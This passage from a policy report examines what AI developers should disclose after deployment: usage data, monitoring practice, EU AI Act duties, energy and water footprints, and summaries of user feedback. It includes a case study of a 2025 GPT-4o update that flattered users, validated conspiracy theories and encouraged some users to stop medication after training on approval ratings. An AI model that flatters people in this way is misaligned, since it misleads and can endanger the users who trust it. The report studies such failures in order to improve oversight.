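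| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or CV screening | Which uses regulators should look at first | The same |
| Use of tools, such as a web browser | How far a system could act on its own | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Minutes of downtime a month | How much harm outages could do as reliance grows | Competition already pushes companies to keep downtime low |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | How much misuse there is and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures |
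| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who know they are sharing may not be typical |

Pratt and Tanjaya ask for much of the same information, plus the total time people spend chatting and information on downstream applications, the products that other companies build on a model. A list of those products would be especially useful after an incident, because it would show who needs a warning if the model has a dangerous fault.

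Sidhu and colleagues want companies to keep a dated record of changes, including model updates, changes to safety filters, new tools and release approvals. They intend this mainly as evidence for investigators, but a short public version would help everyone else interpret incident statistics. If reported incidents double in May, readers need to know whether the company released a new model in April or just installed a better detector.

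Companies shouldn't publish the details of their monitoring methods, which would help people evade the checks, but they could report what share of their traffic they monitor and what proportion of known failures their detectors catch in tests. Developers typically screen messages with fast classifiers, send suspicious ones to slower, more thorough ones, and periodically review stored logs. Sidhu and colleagues advise companies to record false alarms and missed cases and to readjust detectors after major updates, so a well-run company would already have most of these figures.

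Stein and colleagues argue that all this information is much more useful when somebody links it. Suppose that appeals against benefit decisions rise sharply in ten cities. The company hosting a model might be able to show that benefit offices in eight of them had recently started using it. The software firm could add that the offices use it to check claims, not just to write letters. A government would then know where to investigate, though this information wouldn't prove that the model caused the appeals.

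### What EU law requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must have a written monitoring plan and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 72 does not require the provider to publish the data or send them to an authority on a schedule, so Stein and colleagues overstate the duty when they describe it as mandatory reporting of metrics. Authorities can ask to see the technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan.

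A provider of CV-screening software might, for instance, track how often the software ranks women below equally qualified men. The provider would not have to tell the public how many applicants the software rejected or which employers used it.

Article 72 has the same timing problem as Article 73. It is in force, but lawmakers postponed the requirements that providers are supposed to check. The provider of that CV-screening software would be monitoring its compliance with rules that don't apply until December 2027.

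For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice requires signatories to gather information after release that helps them judge whether a model's systemic risks are still acceptable. It suggests methods such as analysing logs in ways that protect privacy and watching public forums for patterns of use. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their models, which lets the evaluators test a model but doesn't show them how the public uses it.

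Because the measure concerns systemic risk, a developer could probably comply without counting how many people ask about medicines. The measure also does little to inform the public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the AI Act requires little public transparency from developers of these models. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document.

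### What companies publish

Anthropic has been a leader among large developers in publishing information about usage. Its tool Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations, leave out private details and group similar ones, so analysts see the groups rather than individual chats. Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations, and its Economic Index uses a similar method to show which work tasks people do with Claude. These publications mostly give shares of conversations. Shares can show that coding is more common than medical advice, but calculating an incident rate also requires the total number of conversations.

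OpenAI's usage study, published in September 2025, reported that about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending some 18 billion messages, more than 70% of which were unrelated to work. The study covered only consumer accounts, so its totals would help someone calculate how often ChatGPT gives the public bad advice, but not how often a CV-screening product built on an OpenAI model wrongly rejects an applicant.

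Both companies also publish reports on misuse, describing hackers and propagandists whose accounts they have closed. Security teams elsewhere can learn a lot from these reports, but the reports are poor evidence of how common misuse is, because the companies choose which cases to describe and can't describe those they missed.

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues compared 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency. The December 2025 edition gives these average scores on matters that arise mostly after release:

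| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usage data, such as the amount of use and its geography | 25% |
| Impact, such as which products, companies and governments use the model | 29% |
| Monitoring after release, such as procedures for reporting incidents | 43% |
| Policies on acceptable use | 69% |

Companies are much more willing to publish their rules for users than data on actual use. None of the 13 developers gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. They disclosed more about versions. All 13 published a change log, but six, including Meta and Amazon, published no protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

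The average score across all subjects fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the test became harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. Also, only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

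A developer can score well on usage without making the figures public. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, both scored well, yet both said they lack key information on how their customers use the models. A developer can fairly earn credit on the Index by admitting this and naming whoever has the information, but readers still don't get the figures.

#### Eleven developers' monitoring policies

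Sidhu and colleagues looked at what eleven developers say about monitoring after release in their published safety frameworks. Four of the practices concern operational information.

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring the model's outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Responding to and investigating incidents | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Tracing outputs after they leave the system | 2 | 0 | 9 |

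Only Microsoft and NVIDIA had an explicit practice for tracing outputs. NVIDIA says it embeds watermarks in its models' outputs. OpenAI was one of five developers with a vague commitment on incident response, because it mentions a plan but gives no operational details.

The survey covers what companies write down, which can differ from what they do. It lists Anthropic as not mentioning user monitoring, although Anthropic has analysed a million of its users' conversations. An explicit policy also doesn't show that monitoring works, because a company can truthfully say that classifiers check every answer even if they miss most of the dangerous ones.

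### Published totals or access to conversations

Companies can share usage data by publishing totals and keeping the conversations to themselves, or by letting vetted researchers study the conversations. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, favour the second option and want regulators to require companies to provide access for vetted researchers and other outside assessors.

The best argument for detailed access is that published totals cover only what a company thought to measure. If a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, a chart of popular topics won't show it. The choice of categories can also hide useful information. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) has a category for writing, which includes personal communication. A tenant's request for a letter to fight an eviction would probably be counted as writing, although a housing regulator would want to know about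 the eviction. Someone with access to the conversations could sort them into different categories.

In November 2024, none of the twelve developers that Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed had tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders. Researchers have therefore built their own collections. The Australian study uses WildChat, whose creators offered free access to chatbots in return for permission to collect the conversations. It contains 37,845 conversations from Australia between April 2023 and July 2025, or about 45 a day. A problem that arises in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about four times. People who agree to share their conversations in return for free access may well use chatbots differently from everyone else.

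*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected complete chat histories donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were recruited through a crowd-work website. A script removed names and contact details on each person's device before the upload. Academics can apply for part of the collection if they agree not to identify anyone, share the data or use it commercially. This is a sensible model for vetted access and needed no cooperation from OpenAI, but it relies on volunteers.

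#### The privacy objection

People share private information with chatbots. In a survey of ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47% said they had used the chatbot for advice on health and wellness, 35% for personal finances and 27% for mental health support.

Removing names doesn't solve the privacy problem. The donation study reports that its script cannot reliably remove descriptions of life events, workplaces and other people. A user can agree to share a conversation about a brother's drinking without the brother's consent. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines the risk that a language model could infer demographic traits from chats that never state them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has replaced names or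 combined records.

Some methods reduce the privacy risk. Pratt and Tanjaya mention differential privacy, which adds small random errors to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. An error of ten people barely affects a count of 60,000 but ruins a count of 12, so the method suits common uses better than rare harms. Stein and Dunlop describe software that lets researchers analyse data on a server without seeing the data itself. That would probably work better for rare harms, although researchers who can't read the conversations may miss problems they didn't expect.

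People are rightly more worried about access by governments than by academics. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats limits political freedom, and compare the extreme case to proposals for scanning WhatsApp messages. They mention arguments for monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That seems a good limit on government monitoring. A regulator can learn how many people ask a chatbot about medicines without reading their questions.

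#### The trade-secret objection

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep usage data private. Usage figures by sector or region could show a rival where to sell. Pratt and Tanjaya add that contracts with business customers may prohibit a developer from revealing how those customers use its model, and that publishing the figures may attract legal scrutiny.

Other industries already share comparable data with governments. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes them for economic research. A 2017 law also lets it compel businesses to answer its surveys. Stein and colleagues add that limited publication might help the economy, because new firms could see which customers are poorly served. That public benefit is unlikely to persuade the companies that already serve those customers.

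Giving the data only to a regulator would avoid the commercial problem, but Stein and colleagues cite cases from other industries in which full confidentiality led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the figures in broad ranges and after a delay. For example, learning that between 5% and 10% of a chatbot's use last year was in healthcare would help a health regulator much more than a competitor.

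The case for published totals is stronger as a general rule, because they cost little to publish, anyone can read them and they carry much less risk to privacy. But they are trustworthy only if somebody can check them. The best use of vetted access would be to let a few researchers test whether a company sorts its conversations correctly and study harms too rare or subtle to appear in a total.

### Why makers of open-weight models can't supply the same data

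Developers that release a model's weights cannot see most of the model's use, because those conversations never reach them. Five of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had released the weights of their main model.

When the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have usage data, another company often does, such as the cloud company that hosts the model or a software firm that runs it on rented servers. The data become nearly impossible to collect only when thousands of people and small firms run the model on their own hardware. A usage-reporting rule should therefore apply to large hosts and application developers as well as to the companies that train models. Otherwise a popular service could avoid reporting by building on open weights.

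Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that developers of highly capable open models explore digital signatures or "fingerprints" to follow a model after release. As of November 2024, none of the developers they reviewed had added and tracked such identifiers. Even a reliable watermark would show only that a text came from a certain model, not how many people use that model, and anyone with the weights can try to remove the watermark. The second draft of the Code of Practice called it an "open question" how to monitor open models without harming the people who build on them.

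Open developers can still publish the information they have, including version histories, known faults, the safeguards in the original release and the larger products they know are built on their models. They could also survey the companies that build on their models. Download counts are a poor substitute for usage data because one download can serve a million people, and an automated testing system can download the same model a thousand times without serving anyone.

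## What environmental information should be shared

Incident reports can miss environmental harm from AI systems that are working normally. Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant opens the wrong valve, and the escaping solvent kills the fish in a river. This is a serious incident under the EU AI Act if the damage is grave enough. A data centre that takes water from the same river every day to cool the computers behind a chatbot could do more harm over ten years, but nobody would file an incident report because nothing malfunctioned.

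Frameworks tend to put both a spill and the steady use of energy, water and hardware under "the environment", but the two need different kinds of reporting. A spill has a date and a cause, so a law can set a deadline for reporting it. Steady use has no single event from which to count a deadline, and outsiders will learn about it only if companies publish figures on a schedule.

### What Partnership on AI and the EU want companies to record

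Pratt and Tanjaya list computing power, energy, emissions, water use and data centre locations as environmental indicators. They treat usage data as a prerequisite, since nobody can work out a model's total footprint without knowing how much people use it. They also found that much of the research on environmental impact is led by universities, civil society groups and watchdogs, which have to estimate figures that the companies could measure.

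The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models consume. It exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's Code of Practice includes a form for this, the Model Documentation Form, which covers training much better than daily use.

| | Training | Daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Megawatt-hours, measured or estimated | No field |
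| Computation | Number of operations | Number of operations for a test task that the provider describes |
| Emissions, water and hardware manufacture | No field | No field |

A footnote explains that the energy a model needs in daily use depends on more than the model itself, so providers enter only the computation. But the authorities can't easily convert this number into energy. Suppose the test task takes 5.1 × 10^17 operations on a chip that draws 700 watts and can perform 10^15 operations a second. If the chip runs at 40% of its capacity, the task uses about 250 watt-hours (Wh). At 10%, with the same power draw, it uses about 1,000 Wh. A provider that runs its own model could measure the electricity directly.

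Few people will see even the training figure. The AI Office and national authorities can get it only on request, and only if they need it for their work under the Act. The energy section is not intended for businesses that build products on the model, and publication is voluntary.

### From one request to a year's emissions

The basic calculation multiplies the number of requests by the energy each one uses, then adjusts for the data centre and the electricity grid. Take an invented chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day:

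1. The servers use 0.3 Wh per request, or 30 megawatt-hours a day.
2. Cooling and power conversion add 20%. Engineers express this as a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, the ratio of the building's total energy to the energy its computers use. The total is now 36 megawatt-hours.
3. The local grid emits 400 grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour. (CO₂e converts all greenhouse gases into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.) The chatbot therefore causes 14.4 tonnes of emissions a day, or about 5,300 tonnes a year.
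4. Cooling uses 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of server energy, or 34,500 litres a day.

On a cleaner grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same chatbot would cause 1.8 tonnes of emissions a day. It is therefore hard to judge a model's efficiency from its emissions alone, or its harm to the climate from its energy use alone.

### Google's measurement of a median prompt

Google has published the most detailed measurement by a large developer. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked the power that Google's machines drew while serving its Gemini assistant. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water (about five drops), and caused 0.03 grams of CO₂e emissions.

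The energy figure depends on how much of the data centre they count:

| What the figure includes | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips only, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 Wh |
| AI chips only, in all the data centres | 0.14 Wh |
| Plus processors and memory | 0.20 Wh |
| Plus idle machines that wait for busy periods | 0.22 Wh |
| Plus cooling and other overhead | 0.24 Wh |

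Google deserves credit for publishing the most inclusive of these figures. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compared 132 published energy estimates for AI tasks and found only one that fully counted idle machines. But Google's figure of 0.24 Wh leaves out training, the networks outside its data centres and the user's device.

#### Purchased or local electricity

The emissions figure uses the market-based method, which credits a company for the clean energy it buys. Google's electricity emitted 94 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024 by this method, and 345 grams by the location-based method, which counts what the local grids emit.

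At 94 grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour, the median prompt's electricity causes about 0.023 grams of emissions, and making the hardware adds another 0.010. At 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the total rises from 0.033 to 0.093 grams, almost three times as much. Companies should publish both totals. The lower one reflects contracts for clean energy, which can help to build wind farms, but a regulator needs the higher one to know what happens when a data centre joins a coal-heavy grid.

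Google's water figure has a similar gap. It counts the water used to cool data centres but not the water power plants use to generate the electricity (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*). A UN report estimates that a text prompt uses about 29 millilitres, more than 100 times Google's figure, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*. Readers can't tell which figure to believe unless they know what each one counts.

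#### Median or mean

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few energy-intensive prompts can distort the mean. They ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, found the one that handled the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. This figure is reasonable for describing a typical prompt but wrong for calculating total energy use.

Here is an invented service with 1,000 requests, using Bahi's central estimates for each kind of task:

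| Task | Requests | Energy each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 980 | 0.34 Wh | 333 Wh |
| Answer with long reasoning | 15 | 4.7 Wh | 71 Wh |
| Task for a coding agent | 5 | 150 Wh | 750 Wh |
| All | 1,000 | Median 0.34 Wh, mean 1.15 Wh | 1,154 Wh |

Multiplying the median by 1,000 would give 340 Wh and miss 70% of the energy. The five agent tasks use almost two-thirds of the total.

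A median can also exaggerate progress. Google's median energy per prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the fall to better models. But under their method, moving most users to a smaller model would cut the median sharply even if the heaviest prompts used as much energy as before. The mean would show whether the heaviest prompts were still using that much.

### Mistral's life-cycle study

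The French developer Mistral AI took a broader approach. Its *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers the Large 2 model from server manufacture onwards. The consultancy Carbone 4 did the analysis with support from France's environmental agency, and described it as the first audited study of its kind from a major AI developer (Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025)).

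| | Large 2, including training and 18 months of use | One 400-token answer (roughly a page of text) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e | 1.14 grams of CO₂e |
| Water | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 millilitres |
| Depletion of metals and minerals, as the equivalent in antimony | 660 kilograms | 0.16 milligrams |

Mistral's answer appears to cause 38 times the emissions of Google's prompt, but much of this gap comes from the accounting. Mistral based its figure on local-grid electricity, and doing the same for Google would reduce the gap to about 12 times. The two companies also count hardware differently, and Google's figure is for a median prompt, while Mistral's is for a fixed-length answer from a large model. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for deciding which company is greener.

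The study has two big omissions. It gives no electricity figure per answer, so readers can't recalculate the emissions for another grid. It also doesn't separate training from use, as the programmer Willison (2026) complained. The 20,400 tonnes equal the emissions of about 18 billion answers, but readers can't tell how much came from training without knowing how many answers the model gave. Mistral AI itself calls the study a first approximation, partly because nobody has published a reliable inventory of what it takes to make the chips.

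#### Adding the cost of development

The split between development and serving users matters because development may use more energy. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) compares three estimates of how much energy companies use for development per watt-hour used to serve users: 0.67, 1.5 and 2.5 Wh. None of the estimates comes from measuring a whole development fleet. Purely as an illustration, including development energy at these ratios would raise the 0.24 Wh for Google's prompt to 0.40, 0.60 or 0.84 Wh.

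Development includes failed experiments, the creation of artificial training data and the later stages of training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) recommends reporting the resources used in each stage, or at least a simple multiple of those used in the final training run. The EU's form has a single figure for training energy and doesn't specify whether to include failed experiments, so two honest providers could report very different figures.

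### Long agent tasks

Estimates of the energy used for short chat answers are now fairly consistent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain what he had counted. A 2026 study by Microsoft researchers, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for large models in efficient data centres. Bahi found that five independent estimates for typical chat services all fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

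Couch (2026) objected in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that public debate concentrates on the "median query", which doesn't describe a session with a coding agent. One instruction can lead an agent to call its model hundreds of times, and the model rereads the earlier steps each time. Providers cache some of this text, which reduces the computation needed to reread it, but none of them publishes how much energy rereading cached text takes.

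Bahi gives Couch's estimates per million tokens (pieces of words): 1,950 Wh for text the model writes, 390 Wh for new text it reads and 39 Wh for cached text it reads again. Suppose an agent writes 20,000 tokens, reads 100,000 new ones and re-reads two million:

- Writing uses 39 Wh.
- Reading new text uses 39 Wh.
- Re-reading uses 78 Wh.

The total is 156 Wh, and half of it comes from re-reading text, the least certain part of the estimate. Another analyst in Bahi's database, Zeke Hausfather, assumes re-reading could take from 1% to 25% of the energy of reading new text. With that range, the same task would use between 86 and 273 Wh.

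Agents can also hand work to other agents. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) warns that the main agent's records may not fully show these extra calls, so even a careful customer could undercount them. A useful disclosure would give the energy used per token, by token type, and per completed task, because the number of prompts is almost irrelevant when one prompt can start an hour of work.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

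Google's 2026 environmental report shows why figures per prompt aren't enough. The company's electricity use rose from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025 (Joshi, *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, 2026). Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026) puts the increase at 37%, after 27% the year before. Emissions rose by 18% and water use by 34% (Webnews, *L'IA consuma energia come non mai*, 2026).

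Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* notes that the reassuring figures for a single prompt look odd beside the enormous totals. At 0.34 Wh each, the 18 billion messages that people sent ChatGPT every week in 2025 would need an average of about 36 megawatts. Google as a whole averaged about 4,900 megawatts that year. Chat evidently accounts for a small part of large technology companies' electricity use.

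The company total can't show how much of the rest is AI, because it also covers search, video and cloud services for other businesses. Joshi thinks the rise is almost certainly due to generative AI. That is probably true of most of the rise, but only Google can publish the breakdown. Joshi also notes that Amazon stopped disclosing its electricity data several years ago.

Companies have made less progress on publishing figures for single requests. In the sources that Bahi reviewed up to late 2026, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral had published any, all in 2025. No provider had published measurements for its agents or closed video models.

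### Which format helps whom

One of the three main proposals for how companies should report is a figure per request. Mistral AI suggests that companies could be required to publish the footprint of training a model and of each use, while reporting the ratio between use and the whole life cycle would be optional. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) compares such disclosure to the EU's energy labels for appliances, which help shoppers choose an efficient fridge. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) also favours labels or indicators, because it considers very ambitious international regulation unrealistic for now.

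The second kind of information is a regular total for each large service. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that services handling more than 10 million queries a day report their energy use, emissions and power usage effectiveness (PUE) every quarter. It would also require disclosure of the energy used to train models with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

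The third is to cover AI in company sustainability reports. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, would help companies do this.

None of these gives local residents what they need, so the table adds a fourth format, figures for each data centre.

| Format | Regulator | Business customer | Local community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per request or token | Can compare efficiency, but not plan for demand | Can choose a model and estimate its own emissions | Almost no use |
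| Total per service | Can follow growth and check other figures | Can't find its own share without more data | Little use without locations |
| Company report | Can see the overall trend, but usually not AI's part in it | Little use | Little use |
| Per data centre | Can plan power and water supplies | Little use | Can see the local effects |

#### Customers

Many businesses report their emissions, including those from services they buy. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) finds that the biggest obstacle to accurately counting emissions from AI is the lack of data from the companies that run it. For most business customers, it ranks the electricity from daily use above training, which providers consider more commercially sensitive.

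It also argues that disclosure can benefit providers. In one case, replacing general assumptions with Google's real hardware and electricity data cut an estimate of training emissions 88-fold. The simplest solution would be for providers to list energy use next to the number of tokens on each customer's bill.

#### Regulators

A regulator needs to know total electricity use, because even an efficient service can overload a grid if enough people use it. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each requested 20 short answers and ten agent tasks a day, the requests would draw about 63 gigawatts, close to the average for all the world's data centres combined in 2026. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that a regulator could plan very badly if it looked only at chat.

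The trade-secret objection to publishing usage figures also applies to energy totals, because a rival could divide a company's total energy by its average energy per request and learn how many requests it receives. Reporting energy totals in broad ranges would also help. FlowingData's *Unknowable energy footprint* reports that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory consider current disclosures too thin for reasonable projections and have suggested anonymised data-sharing.

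#### Investors and the Partnership on AI draft

Partnership on AI's draft applies to the company as a whole and creates no new duties. It covers how a company governs AI, how AI affects its strategy, how it manages the risks and what it measures. The draft gives energy, water and biodiversity as examples of environmental impact, but it sets no units or methods and lets each company choose its metrics. It notes that none of the three leading sets of reporting standards has a topic devoted to AI.

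Companies would disclose only "material" information, meaning information that could influence a reader's decisions. What counts as material therefore depends on the reader. A data centre that takes a fifth of a small town's water could be immaterial to investors in a company worth trillions of dollars, but would matter greatly to the town. The international ISSB standards cover only effects on the company's finances, while the GRI standards cover the company's effects on people and the environment. The European standards cover both, so they suit environmental information best.

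The draft is a good way to get boards and investors to pay attention to AI's environmental impact. But it's a poor substitute for common metrics, because two companies could both follow it and still publish figures that aren't comparable.

#### Local communities

People who live near a data centre need figures for that site, including the source of its water, its water use in the driest month and its peak demand for power. A global average is of little use to them. Suppose the site's computers draw 50 megawatts and its cooling uses 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, Google's average. It would consume about 1.4 million litres of water a day, enough to fill over half an Olympic swimming pool. That may be harmless beside a large lake but a serious problem in a dry town in August.

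Companies should report water and electricity use together, because air cooling saves water but can use more energy. They should also report both how much water a site withdraws and how much it consumes. For each prompt's water use, Elsworth and colleagues report only consumption, although Google returns about a fifth of the water it withdraws.

Environmental information about a new data centre is most useful before construction. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) calls for an environmental impact assessment of every project, and for local people to have clear information and a say in the decision. Annual reports can then show whether the company kept to its forecast.

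#### A common method

All of these formats would work better if companies counted the same things. The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt detailed rules for measuring and calculating energy use. Until it does, each provider describes its own method on the EU's form. Such rules could require providers to count whole data centres, including idle machines, report the mean as well as the median, and separate development from daily use. Providers should also report agents as a separate category.

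## How user feedback should be summarised

A company cannot meter the quality of its chatbot's answers as it does a data centre's electricity and water use, and it often learns of a bad answer only when somebody complains. User feedback includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written comments, complaints and error reports. A summary combines many of these without publishing the individual records.

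### What people notice and monitors miss

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. It found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest.

The 38.3% is easy to misread because it includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers as well as from customers, and because nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, when monitoring is usually weaker. Most of the serious incidents were slow services or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or a faulty content filter. But user reports help most with bad output, because the system can return a useless answer without an error message.

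Human reports were also more accurate. About 6.6% were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. But human reports took longer to resolve, partly because an automated alert often links to a troubleshooting guide, while a customer may write only "it's broken". A good feedback form should therefore ask for the details an engineer needs.

Some harm never triggers an alert. Sidhu and colleagues point out that when a failure's effects are spread out, detecting it may depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

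### What companies do with feedback now

Pratt and Tanjaya wanted developers to do four things with feedback: explain how people can give it, combine the records into summaries, disclose how they follow it up, and give people a reason to take part. They found plenty of email addresses, forms and community portals. But developers rarely published summaries, and they disclosed little about how they responded or fixed problems. The main visible incentive was the bug bounty, a payment for finding a specific flaw. Some developers may follow up complaints carefully without telling anyone, but outsiders can't know whether they do.

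Many people may never find a product's feedback form. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the feedback tools in 32 products, six of them from eBay, a partner in the study. Common problems included tools that were hard to find and unclear wording. The study also found no official standard for such tools. If a company's complaint button is hard to find, a low number of complaints is weak evidence of how well the product works.

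In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form for users in the EU. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers from ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI answered only one of the reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports from one invented user are a small test, but OpenAI could show whether the result was typical by publishing its response rate.

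OpenAI states on its *Trust & transparency* page that it sent 126,597 child-safety reports to an American clearing house in the first half of 2026. It also publishes figures on government requests for user data. None of these figures show what ChatGPT's users complained about.

### The update that users liked too much

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the online complaints that followed. The new version flattered people, validated conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

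OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to launch the update. It first gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used the product. The results were good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the ratings and launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

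User ratings probably also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Suppose 10,000 people rate each version, and approval rises from 80% to 84%. Fifty of the people rating the new version had asked about their medicines, and it praised them for stopping their tablets. If 45 of them liked the answer, a breakdown by topic would show 90% approval for medical advice. More detailed categories wouldn't reveal the problem, because users rate the faulty answers highly. A single comment saying "it told me I was brave to stop my tablets" would reveal it, even if the user also gave a thumbs-up.

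This case is good evidence against relying on average ratings, but weaker evidence that ordinary users' comments would have caught the fault before launch, because the early warning came from expert testers and the later one from public posts. Dai and colleagues think the public warning was partly luck, because examples of absurd flattery are funny and easy to share. Reddit threads about people who developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT, in some cases weeks before the update, drew no comparable response at the time.

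In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A summary could do the same by including a second rating from users a month later, when they know how the advice turned out.

### Aggregated individual reporting, step by step

Dai and colleagues want a permanent system that doesn't depend on posts going viral. They call it aggregated individual reporting, and they know of no public version in mainstream use for AI. It would work roughly like this:

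1. **Someone runs the scheme for a particular system.** This could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.
2. **People affected by the system send reports.** They can include users' families and people who never use the system themselves, such as loan applicants.
3. **Each report describes a specific experience.** Depending on the system, it might include a chat transcript, a written comment or the reporter's age and ethnicity.
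4. **The organiser looks for patterns over time.** It might group similar comments, or test whether one group of people reports harm more often than expected.
5. **A pattern leads to action.** A developer can restore an older version, a hospital can change its guidance to staff, and a charity can go to the press or to court.

For example, a hospital might collect doctors' comments about an AI scribe, a tool that writes up appointments. A single comment about a wrong dose looks like a slip, but thirty comments might show that the scribe makes mistakes when patients must take a medicine on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell the manufacturer what to fix.

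Dealing with complaints one at a time can miss such patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. VAERS, the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, does look for patterns, but doctors were the first to notice heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that it was mostly limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by demographic group from the start could have identified those at risk sooner.

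The last step is the weakest, because nobody has to act on the results. A developer that runs its own scheme can ignore them or keep them secret, and outsiders who publish theirs can't change the product. In 2021, Mozilla used reports from volunteers to show that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, especially in languages other than English. YouTube commented publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. A regulator could require developers to reply in writing, within a month, to any pattern of reports that passes an agreed threshold.

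### Finding a pattern with the proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have a simple way to set such a threshold. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares how often a problem appears in reports about one product with how often it appears in reports about all other products. The European Medicines Agency (2006) adopted it for EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects.

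Suppose a regulator collects 10,000 complaints about chatbots in three months, and 1,000 of them concern an invented product called Chatbot X.

| | Wrong medicine doses | All other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| Other chatbots | c = 90 | d = 8,910 | 9,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (30/1,000) / (90/9,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

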